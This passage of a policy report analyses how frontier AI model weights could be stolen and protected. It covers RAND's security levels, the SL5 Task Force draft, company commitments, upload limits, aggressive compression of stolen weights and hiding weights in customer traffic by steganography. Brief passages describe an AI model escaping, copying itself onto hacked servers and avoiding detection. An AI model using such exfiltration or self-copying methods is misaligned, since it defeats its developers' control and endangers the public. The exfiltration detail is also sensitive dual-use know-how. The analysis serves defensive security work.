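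Taking power over other countries would require far more. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. Their examples include a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure all at once. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralise those weapons, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down every missile.

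They think the fastest way there is to have AI do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

Anthropic's findings suggest that current systems fall short of this. Its staff used Mythos 5 extensively before release and concluded that it was not close to replacing them, especially the senior researchers. Anthropic also did not find that AI had doubled its rate of progress in a sustained way, and outside tests by METR were consistent with its view. Even if a system did reach that level, a state that stole it would get only what the developer already had. To gain a monopoly, the state would also need more chips, better engineers or more willingness to take risks than the developer.

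### Losing the lead

The last route to catastrophe doesn't require anyone to misuse the stolen system. The developer learns that someone else has its model, loses the time it was counting on to fix the model's problems, and shortens its tests to stay ahead. The race model in the previous section explains this incentive, and *AI 2027* describes how the events might unfold.

In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain leads the world in AI, and its best Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind. China has roughly 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI. OpenBrain's most valuable product is AI that speeds up the company's own research. Its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster in early 2026, and a thief could gain nearly as much. The company can stop only minor attacks by capable hackers at first, and gradually improves its security to stop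 criminal syndicates. Chinese intelligence believes it can steal the model's weights, but perhaps only once, so China's leaders must choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress. Its safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. In Dean's forecast, China steals this model in early 2027 and the American government finds out within a month. The government then helps OpenBrain improve its security, but protection against the most capable states takes about 12 months to build, even as a national priority. The theft narrows the gap between the two countries and intensifies the race. China also begins to fear sabotage, so it isolates and watches its own researchers.

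For his story, Dean assumes that about 1,000 people at a leading American company worked directly with model weights in late 2024. He also puts the number of staff who know its most valuable research secrets at about 1,000, and assumes that 0.5 per cent of them, or about five people, were passing those secrets to the other side. He bases that rate on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. Security professionals he polled anonymously at workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

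None of this is evidence that a theft will happen or that it would have these effects. The writers chose the events, and they have said that 2027 was their single most likely year for such advanced AI, although their median estimates were later. In a second scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China also steals Agent-2, and DeepCent retrains it for release under its own name. That scenario adds no independent support because it comes from the same group and borrows the same characters. The poll comes closest to outside evidence, but its respondents were people who attend workshops on AI security, and they may worry more about theft than their colleagues do.

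The real events of 2026 give some reason to doubt that competition always overrides caution. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, despite having close rivals. But OpenAI was reacting to its own public failure. A developer whose rival had just obtained its best model would be under more pressure to keep training.

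### Would states sabotage each other first?

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no state would get far enough to dominate the rest. A rival that builds a vastly superior AI puts everyone in danger if it loses control of the system, and has everyone else at its mercy if it keeps control. Other states therefore have a reason to disable the project, and Hendrycks and colleagues believe those states have the means. A bribed insider could corrupt the training data, hackers could attack the cooling or power supply, and, as a last resort, missiles could hit the data centre. Burying the data centre for protection would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars.

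*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which rival states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and says the AI powers are already in it. If this is right, MAIM would block a bid for world power and slow the race that a theft sets off.

One objection is that a state has to know when to strike. Rival governments can see a nuclear test or count missile silos, but an advance in AI may come from an idea that leaves no sign visible from outside. A state could therefore attack a harmless project, or wait for certainty and act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. That could help, but states would have to agree on the rules first.

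Mutual assured destruction also works differently from sabotage. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, and the threat succeeds if no one has to carry it out. Sabotage has to come before the danger is certain, and the victim may regard it as an unprovoked attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states tell one another in advance which acts they would respond to and how, and that they build data centres far from cities. These measures reduce the chance of a war by mistake, but they help less if the victim understands what happened and retaliates anyway.

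Theft also makes an AI system harder to stop, because destroying a data centre stops a training run but doesn't destroy a copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

The proposal is also hard to reconcile with strong security. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to keep their weights from terrorists and small rogue states, yet their deterrent depends on the great powers being able to spy on one another's projects and damage them. A laboratory that could keep out the best intelligence services would weaken the deterrent. But an intruder who can corrupt a model can often copy it too, so a standoff that relies on such intrusions would carry a steady risk of theft. Their example of an escalation ladder puts stolen weights on the same rung as covert sabotage.

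### Better defenders, fewer chips and recovery

One objection to the whole argument is that the developer still has the stolen model, and probably a newer one. Its allies can use these to find weaknesses before the thief does. Anthropic already gives Mythos 5 to vetted partners that defend critical software, and OpenAI plans to expand defenders' access to Astra's hacking abilities. Both companies also have many more chips than a thief with a few servers, so defenders can run thousands of agents for each one the thief runs.

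Defenders have a real advantage in software that updates itself, such as a web browser. Their advantage is smaller at a water company that patches its machines once a year, because an AI can find a flaw in an hour but can't make the company fix it. In biology, Hendrycks and colleagues argue, the attacker has the advantage, since a pathogen can spread long before anyone has developed and distributed a treatment. The defenders' advantage is also weakest in the case central to this argument, where the stolen model is one its developer withheld because it didn't trust it. That developer will hesitate to give the model access to the power grid, even to protect the grid. The defenders would then be using an older, safer system against a group with fewer scruples about using the stolen one.

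A shortage of chips hinders mass surveillance and large research programmes far more than it hinders a targeted intrusion or advice on a weapon. But an AI that had escaped its operators might soon get enough computing power if it was good enough at breaking into other people's servers.

People can also recover from most misuse. Banks restore their records, hospitals go back to paper for a week, and police arrest some of the culprits. Such damage falls well short of Chin's definition of a catastrophe, and it may even help by revealing a theft that would otherwise have stayed secret. This objection should lower estimates of how often a stolen model would lead to disaster, but not to zero, because a pandemic, an entrenched dictatorship and an AI with copies in a hundred places are all hard to reverse. Even after a recovery, the thief still has the model and can try again.

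### Multiplying the links

In an earlier illustration, each of the five links in the argument had a 50 per cent chance of holding. For today's systems, the last link, from a running system to an irreversible catastrophe, is probably much less likely to hold than the others. The table shows why this matters, using different invented numbers, each of which assumes that the earlier links have held. Multiplying the five starting chances gives a total of 0.18 per cent, or about one in 550.

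| Link | Starting chance | Total if this chance alone rises by ten percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The developer holds back a flawed system | 50% | 0.22% |
| Someone steals it | 40% | 0.23% |
| The recipient can run it | 90% | 0.20% |
| The recipient decides to run it | 50% | 0.22% |
| The result is catastrophic and irreversible | 2% | 1.08% |

Adding ten percentage points to the last step, which is the least likely, multiplies the total probability by six, while adding ten points to any other step raises it by a quarter at most. Most disagreement about the danger of theft therefore comes from the last step. If two people agree about every other step, but one puts the last step at 0.2 per cent and the other at 20 per cent, their totals are 0.018 per cent and 1.8 per cent, a hundredfold difference.

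Someone who can't decide between such estimates should average them rather than pick the middle one. If 0.2, 2 and 20 per cent seem equally likely, their average is 7.4 per cent, which makes the total 0.67 per cent, nearly four times the figure for the middle estimate. The highest estimate contributes most of that total, so it deserves the most careful checking.

The links also tend to strengthen together as systems improve. Suppose a more capable model raises the chance of theft to 60 per cent, the chance that the recipient runs it to 70 per cent and the chance of catastrophe to 10 per cent. The total is then 1.9 per cent, more than ten times the starting figure, although no single change looks dramatic. Deliberate misuse doesn't require a flaw, so the first link drops out and the starting total doubles.

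Cutting the chance of any one step between theft and catastrophe by some proportion cuts the total risk by the same proportion. Reducing the chance of theft from 40 to 10 per cent removes three quarters of the risk from theft, whether the chance of the last step is 2 per cent or 20. A developer has little influence over the judgement or chip supply of whoever runs a stolen system, but it can decide how well to guard the system's files.

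## Levels of security for model weights

RAND pairs its five classes of attacker with five security levels. SL1 should stop most operations in class OC1, SL2 most of those in OC2, and so on up to SL5. RAND considered which attackers could use each of its 38 routes to the weights, then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could use the route it blocks. A defence against something only states can do therefore first appears at SL4. RAND then revised the lists with its experts over several rounds, partly to add backup defences.

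### The five levels

**SL1** is ordinary business security. Staff use two-step logins and have only the permissions they need, and the company updates its software regularly and records who opens sensitive files. Modern cloud services provide much of this. RAND advises organisations not to build their own security tools at this stage, because these are more likely to create weaknesses than to fix them. SL1 keeps out hobbyists and people who try the same attack on thousands of companies, but a professional who spends a few weeks on one company may well find an employee who falls for phishing, or a copy of the weights on a laptop.

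**SL2** closes such gaps by applying basic security measures throughout the company. The company keeps weights on servers, not personal devices, and tracks every copy. Staff need a physical security key for sensitive work, guards control entry to the data centre, and outside specialists test the defences. But SL2 does little about dishonest employees. RAND doesn't include insiders among the threats SL2 addresses, though it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

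**SL3** is meant to stop insiders and crime syndicates. The company keeps the weights on a few central, dedicated machines and gives fewer people access. Several people must approve sensitive operations. Researchers reach the model through a hardened interface, a small and heavily checked program that lets them run or test the model but not copy the weights. The company also checks its suppliers, including the makers of its air conditioning, and sets up decoy systems that reveal intruders who touch them.

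An example shows why SL3 needs both fewer people with access to the weights and joint approval. Suppose each of them has an independent one-in-200 chance of being a spy, the rate Dean assumed for staff who know a leading company's research secrets. The top row uses his figure for the number of people who work directly with weights.

| People with access | Chance of at least one spy | Chance of at least two |
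|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 96% |
| 100 | 39% | 9% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.4% |

Requiring two people to approve every copy hardly helps when 1,000 people can give approval, because several of them are probably spies. When only 20 people can, the requirement cuts the risk from 10 per cent to less than half a per cent. It would help less if an honest colleague approved requests without reading them.

**SL4** is meant to withstand the routine operations of leading intelligence agencies. SL3 fails against them because its protections are mostly software, and a state may know of dozens of flaws that the software's makers don't. SL4 therefore puts the most important protections in hardware and keeps the weights in isolated storage. Staff can't bring their own devices near it. The company vets its investors as well as its employees, tests employees' integrity from time to time, and lets its security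 team overrule other departments. Its own specialists regularly test the defenses by trying to steal the weights.

**SL5** is meant to defend against the few operations that the most capable states prioritize above all others. Such a state can spend years placing an employee or corrupting a supplier. Jeffrey Ladish's *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, describes how China obtained plans for the American F-35 fighter. The attackers targeted the less secure of the many companies that worked on the aircraft, then used that access to reach others.

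SL5 allows only software and hardware that the developer makes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. In-house software has its own risk because far fewer people have used it and found its bugs. Except for copies that serve customers, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Anyone who goes near the weights is supervised. Engineers prove mathematically that key hardware does what it should. The model takes the same time to produce every answer, because differences in timing can leak information. Executives and staff who handle sensitive material get personal protection.

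SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25 per cent at SL3, 6 per cent at SL4 and 0.4 per cent at SL5. These figures are invented, and they depend heavily on the layers being independent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance of a weakness that defeats every layer at once, such as an administrator who can switch them all off, the chance at SL5 rises to about 10 per cent. Adding more layers would then barely reduce the risk unless the company also fixed that weakness.

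### What the benchmarks do not claim

RAND presents its lists as a starting point for security teams, not as a complete standard or a set of rules for auditors. The lists give RAND's estimate of the minimum a system needs at each level, but they don't specify which level a particular model should have.

A company also can't make up for a gap in one area by doing more in another. Even perfect protection of the main copy won't prevent theft of the weights if a researcher has left another copy on an ordinary server. A claim to have put in place 90 per cent of the SL4 measures is therefore hard to interpret, because an attacker might exploit a gap left by the missing 10 per cent.

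RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed far more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also insisted that at most a few tens of people should have access to the weights, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical.

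This makes the upper levels less certain than their numbering suggests. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but for SL5 it says only that somebody could plausibly claim this. The levels also assume that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. A company whose own government uses force or spying against businesses at home would find it much harder to protect its weights.

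### Why customers make SL5 difficult

A developer needs to protect its weights during training, research and internal use, while serving customers over the internet, and sometimes on another organisation's computers. SL5 conflicts most directly with serving customers, because the machines holding the weights must accept text from strangers and send data back. An attacker can hide malicious instructions in the requests or smuggle information out in the answers.

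Commercial services also need frequent software changes and quick repairs. Under SL5, engineers couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network to diagnose a fault, even if customers were waiting. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. It recommended research into sealed devices that could run a model without revealing its weights, much as existing devices use a secret key without revealing it.

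Two years later, RAND was more optimistic about one kind of facility. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a data centre that would run finished models at SL5, and says that builders could use proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, hardware links that carry data in only one direction. Because its software is fixed and its outside connections are limited, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. The proposal still needs detailed design and prototypes.

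Fixed software and limited connections would seriously handicap a popular chatbot, but they would matter much less for a model that the developer has decided not to release. Such a model has no customers, and its developer mainly needs to keep it safe while a small group studies its faults. SL5 is therefore most practical for the systems whose theft is the main concern of this report. The difficulty returns if the developer later releases the model, because a thief could use a copy that serves customers at SL3 just as well as the one in the sealed building.

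### What the SL5 Task Force proposes

Most of the detailed public work on SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a collaboration among AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and national security leaders. The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 quickly if they decide they need it.

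Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and hardware, because a company can't add them quickly when they are needed. It builds on a US government catalogue of security controls and lists what SL5 would add.

The draft avoids the problem of serving customers by focusing on a developer that is close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect that by then, frontier models will produce more value by doing research inside the company than by answering the public. The company can then run them on a network with no outside connections.

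Within that network, the weights stay in smaller "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. Only tested and approved code can run in an enclave, and nobody can write and test programs there interactively. AI systems that design experiments run them elsewhere on the network, in confined environments. This gives researchers some freedom while keeping untested code away from the weights.

The buildings would follow American rules for rooms that hold highly classified information. They would have shielded walls, no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following an employee inside. Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers could enter without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times.

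Thiergart and colleagues list several problems they have not solved. They aren't sure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to find spies trained by a leading state, or would need legal powers or information that only a government has. They also doubt that encryption can protect long-distance links between enclaves from such a state. If it can't, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

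Incoming data is another weak point. Training needs enormous amounts of outside text, so a developer can restrict what leaves the network more easily than what enters it. An attacker could sabotage a model by planting material in this text, without stealing the weights. The draft requires developers to screen incoming data, but says that no available method works reliably against a sophisticated attacker. It also leaves to later versions any measures against a misaligned AI trying to escape.

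### Time and cost

The Task Force aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, and to let a company activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's staff profile *Lisa Thiergart* gives a target of one to three months for activation. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. Nobody has yet shown that a working AI company could activate SL5 within six months.

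Cost estimates are rougher. In a February 2024 talk, Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but admitted that he had no well-grounded figure. He also cited a suggestion from RAND's early work that the research might take up to five years. Five years from the talk would be early 2029, close to the Task Force's later target.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposes that the American government own them and run them with industry, after testing the technology in small pilot sites. A pilot site could run finished models but not train large ones. It could also hold a model in an emergency, if the developer discovers only after training that the model is too dangerous to keep in an ordinary data centre.

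Nevo's figure is for buildings that can store and run the best models at full scale. A model that is being studied but not released needs far less hardware. As the earlier examples showed, one copy of a very large open-weight model fits on one to four servers. Nobody has published a price for an SL5 room of that size, but it would surely cost much less than a full data centre. Such a room wouldn't protect the model during training, when the weights are on thousands of chips and many engineers work on them.

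### What developers have promised

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework for managing severe risks used RAND's scale. They recommended SL2 for models that could substantially help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Nevo objects that SL2 would not stop a crime syndicate or a dishonest employee from stealing a model, even one that could help someone cause mass casualties.

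Google DeepMind also said that the whole field would have to adopt the highest of these levels. If three companies have equally capable models and two of them are impossible to rob, a thief can still steal from the third. But companies can also use this argument as an excuse to wait, since each can say that its own security would achieve little until the others act. The argument is weakest for a company that is well ahead, because a thief can't get an equivalent model anywhere else.

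Nevo criticized OpenAI's framework because the version he read committed the company to no concrete security measures, even for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. OpenAI has since faced a stricter test with Astra, because its rules for Critical models apply during development as well as after release. In August 2026, a few weeks before it rated Astra Critical, OpenAI said it had paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. The pause indicates that security requirements can interrupt valuable work at a leading company, but it does not show which attackers the new controls would stop.

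Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. So a failure to protect the weights would not necessarily stop the company from training a more dangerous model. A successful theft could also eliminate the company's lead, in which case it would not pause under this policy.

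*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the written policies of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve policies would have scored 54 per cent. The scores cover all of risk management, not security alone, and predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy.

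Stelling and colleagues found that many companies write in their policies that they "may consider" an important step or will take it "as appropriate", which makes it hard to tell later whether they kept their word. Several also judge risks relative to what competitors are doing. If every company does this, standards can fall throughout the industry without any single company appearing reckless.

### What outsiders know about actual security

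A developer's written policy doesn't show how hard its weights are to steal. The public estimates come mostly from people who know the companies but can't publish what they have seen. Ladish's informed guess in early 2024 was that most AI laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. In *Security*, a talk given in May, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much lower. She added that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own machines, which SL2 forbids.

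Other assessments reach similar conclusions. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 investigation that found neither data centres nor AI laboratories secure enough to stop a state from stealing weights. *After Mythos*, published in 2026 by the AI policy think tank IAPS, judged most frontier companies vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. If that is right about criminals, most companies had not reliably reached SL3.

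These judgements are not fully independent, because few people study AI security and they often talk to the same companies. But Anthropic has also admitted that a determined, highly capable state might gain access to the unrestricted biological abilities of Mythos 5, which suggests that one of the most security-conscious developers does not believe it has reached SL5. This admission is better evidence than an outsider's guess, because a company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness.

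The draft SL5 standard lists senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic among the people who helped with it, which is a sign of interest. But the draft says that being listed does not mean endorsing its contents, and the listing does not commit either company to following the standard.

Companies also have no agreed security test to pass. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts, found no security standard specifically for AI data centres. Ordinary standards fit these centres badly, according to FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026). For example, monitoring tools that work in a normal office network may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI data centre, and most standards barely cover stray electronic signals.

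Work on security standards has begun. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop held by America's standards agency, NIST (2026), included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework for an AI data centre standard. That month, NIST also published a draft analysis of the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in their protection.

Even a good standard would mainly check whether a company had installed the right measures. The most direct evidence of security would come from skilled people trying to steal the weights and failing. Nevo proposes having American intelligence and military hackers attack important AI systems every three months, using secret software flaws, break-ins and the passwords of real employees. One failed attempt wouldn't prove that a foreign state would also fail, but several in a row would be much more convincing than a list of installed measures.

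### The cost to research

Strict security slows research down in many small ways. Researchers wait for approval before they run an experiment or install a tool. They can discuss ideas with fewer colleagues and hear about fewer results from other teams. Thiergart thinks the compartmentalisation usual in secret American government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity prohibitively. She also says that government clearances take too long, that many key engineers aren't American citizens, and that few of them would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

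Safety research could suffer more than other work, because people who look for faults in a model need close access to its weights to question it at length, retrain it and examine its internal activity. If only 20 people have that access, fewer people can look for the fault that made the developer hold the model back. A hardened interface can reduce this problem by letting more researchers run approved experiments without direct access to the weights, though its designers can't anticipate every experiment researchers might want.

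Security can also protect a developer's lead, but it can slow research. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer is five months ahead and strict security slows its research by a fifth. After a year it has done 9.6 months' worth of work, so its lead has shrunk by 2.4 months. A theft would have wiped out the whole lead. Security that reliably prevents theft therefore preserves more of the lead on average only if the chance of theft that year would otherwise have been above 48 per cent. For a developer with a 12-month lead, the threshold is 20 per cent.

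Companies in a close race therefore have the weakest competitive reason to accept strict security. But competitive reasons don't account for the harm a stolen system would do to everyone else. Nevo makes the same point about sabotage. If a foreign state plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in a future war, the developer loses no profit in peacetime, so it has too little reason to pay to prevent the sabotage.

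### Whether companies are on track

Ladish expected top states to make leading AI companies a priority target, and argued that the companies are not on track to stop them. Stopping them requires SL5, which is slow and expensive to build. If only one company paid for it, that company would fall behind its competitors. Ladish thought commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but probably no further.

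The best reply is that companies don't need SL5 yet and can raise security as their models become more dangerous. Spending tens of billions of dollars to protect a model that will soon have a free equivalent would be wasteful. RAND generally recommends that a company complete one level before it pays for the next. Lower levels also help a lot, even if a leading state can still steal the model. On the assumptions used earlier for the unilateralist's curse, cutting the number of recipients from nine to one lowers the chance that somebody runs a bad system from 79 to 16 per cent. A state that steals a model for its own use also has a reason to keep it away from terrorists.

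Security has to improve before the danger increases. A developer might learn a few weeks after training that a model can automate research or has a serious fault. If building a secure facility then takes two years, only the old defences protect the model in the meantime. RAND therefore advises companies that may need to meet several security levels within a few years to start on the slowest measures early.

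The Task Force and Nevo want to keep the benefits of working in stages while avoiding this delay. They would develop the buildings, hardware and vetting procedures now, and accept the daily restrictions only when a model warrants them. This answers Ladish better than waiting does, but somebody still has to pay for facilities that may stand partly unused. Companies have the same competitive reasons not to volunteer, so Nevo's proposal relies on government money.

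The timing of the switch would also matter. Six months is a long time if open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones, and a thief would have good reason to act before the switch was complete. Moving a model into an SL5 facility also does nothing about copies already stolen. A developer that expects to need SL5 for a model should therefore have it in place before training begins.

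## Limiting what can leave, and binding weights to hardware

A thief who has broken into a developer's servers still has to get the weights out. A file of several terabytes takes a while to send, and the developer can make it take longer by limiting how much data leaves its computers. It can also keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside chips it trusts, so that a copy taken from anywhere else is useless. Developers aiming for SL3 to SL5 need defences like these because they can't count on keeping every intruder out.

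### How long it takes to send a model

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the connection gives the shortest possible time for the theft.

| Speed available to the thief | 1 TB file | Same file compressed tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |

At the highest transfer speed, a theft that starts at midnight finishes before staff arrive. At the lowest speed, staff have three months to notice the intruder, or nine days if the thief can compress the weights.

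Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed limiting outgoing data to prevent the theft of weights. Most secrets, such as emails and source code, are small enough to send out under almost any limit, but weights are so large that a strict limit might stop even an intruder who controlled every server running the model from stealing them, while the company went on serving customers. Anthropic already limits outgoing data for this reason, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

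Separate equipment has to enforce the limit, since an intruder who controls the servers could otherwise switch it off. The limit also has to cover every copy of the weights, and it can't stop someone from carrying out a hard drive. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an intruder could also copy an encrypted backup from a less guarded system and then need to get only the key past the limit. A typical key is 32 bytes, which takes less than a thousandth of a second to send even at 1 megabit a second.

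### Compressing the stolen file

Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but those models have to work straight away. A thief can compress a model further, because the recipient can repair the damage with more training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, measured how much further on two small open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, with about 1.5 and 7 billion weights. They compressed each model, repaired it and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

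| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

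The smaller model lost 1.6 points when its file shrank 14-fold, while the larger one lost 22 points when its file shrank 11-fold. This may be partly because the researchers retrained the larger model on 50 million tokens of text after compression and the smaller one on a billion. A recipient with more computing power might recover more of the lost performance. A model with random weights scored little better than guessing after the same training, so the recovered ability must have come from the compressed weights.

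Brown and colleagues also claim that thieves could compress a model up to 100-fold with little loss, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They found that the weights of Llama-3-70B, a larger model, stayed close to the originals even after 160-fold compression, but they did not test whether the compressed model still worked.

Some newer models are also already partly compressed, so they can't shrink as much. Kimi K3 stores most of its weights in about four bits each, so compressing them to 1.15 bits would shrink its file about 3.5-fold rather than 14-fold. A multiple-choice exam could also miss damage that only appears in long tasks. A defender should still plan for a tenfold reduction, but nobody has shown that a frontier model can be compressed that much without damage.

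The same study tested three defences. One was to train a model to be harder to compress, but this made the compressed file only 3 to 10 per cent larger, and the results were noisy. Another, which Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023, regularly rearranges the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, though rebuilding a whole model looked much harder.

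The researchers had more success with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when the developer made a particular copy. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second. The full message was still readable after a short period of further training, but they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the watermark. Heavy compression changes nearly every number in the file, so it might also damage the pattern.

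### Why a total limit is not enough

A popular service sends out so much data that a thief could hide the whole model in it. Brown and colleagues consider a service that sends ten pages of text a day to each of 100 million users, or about 3 TB a day in total. Their example model, roughly based on GPT-4, takes up 3.6 TB, so a limit high enough for the normal text would also let the whole model out in 29 hours. If each user also receives one image a day, the time falls to 34 minutes.

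A thief couldn't use all of that traffic, because the data has to reach accounts the thief controls. It also has to look like ordinary answers, so the thief needs steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief has at most 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of each answer. The time needed is the size of the file divided by the hidden data that all the accounts receive in a day. Their formula gives these results:

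| What each account receives in a day | Full file | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The 32-fold compression is stronger than any they tested on MMLU, so the right-hand column is close to a worst case. The thief's chance of success also depends heavily on the risk of discovery. If the developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing each day, as Brown and colleagues assume, the six-month theft succeeds 83 per cent of the time, but at 1 per cent a day that falls to 15 per cent.

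The table also suggests a cheap way to make the connection out of the language model's servers much narrower. The developer can have those servers send out only text, and produce speech, images and video on other machines that have no access to the language model's weights.

Even then, the normal flow of text may be about as large as the file. A reply in the discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* calls this reasonably likely for a company's most capable model, and says the method makes sense only if the two are similar in size. In another comment's example, a thief who hides 128 bytes in each of a billion sessions a month would take five to six months to steal a 0.64 TB model.

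A developer can tighten its output limit by compressing its own answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) propose that the protected server send a compressed answer to a smaller, less sensitive model outside, which turns it back into text for the customer. Text compresses well because a language model can predict most of it, so the server needs to send only what the smaller model would not have guessed. Using small models adapted to particular topics, Rinberg and colleagues compressed real chatbot conversations to about 9 per cent of their size without changing a word. If compression lets the developer cut its output limit tenfold, that offsets a thief's tenfold compression of the stolen weights. But both ends must compute exactly the same predictions, because a tiny difference can garble the rest of the answer.

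In their most extreme version, the large model only answers ten yes-or-no questions from the small one. The researchers tried this on problems that the large model could solve and the small one could not. With this help, the small model solved between 7 and 72 per cent of them, depending on the test. But it did about as well when it answered its own questions. Having the large model answer them changed the result by between −4 and +9 percentage points, even though the large model had been given the correct solutions. Customers of a service that relied on this method would therefore mostly get what the small model can do by itself.

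An output limit is much more effective for a model the developer has not released. Suppose 20 researchers studying it take out a total of 100 megabytes of text a day, which is far more than they could read. At that rate, stealing 1 TB of weights would take 27 years, or nearly three years if the thief compressed them tenfold. Bulky research data, such as records of the model's internal activity, would have to stay inside the protected network.

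### Checking that answers are genuine

A developer that serves a model to the public can check whether the answers it sends out came from the model. A thief who hides stolen data in an answer usually has to change some of the words, and the developer can check for such changes by working out which words the model should have written. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* uses this method, and assumes that an intruder fully controls the server running the model and that an accomplice outside poses as a customer.

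The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using a pseudo-random number. A starting value called a seed determines the pseudo-random numbers, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should produce the same answer. A gateway between the server and the customer records each prompt and answer, along with the seed and the exact versions of the model and its code.

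Later, a separate verification server takes a random sample of the records and runs each prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model. A single pass over the finished text gives the probabilities at every position, and the server uses these and the recorded seed to work out which token the software should have picked. This pass is typically three to five times faster than writing the answer again, because the chips handle all the positions together.

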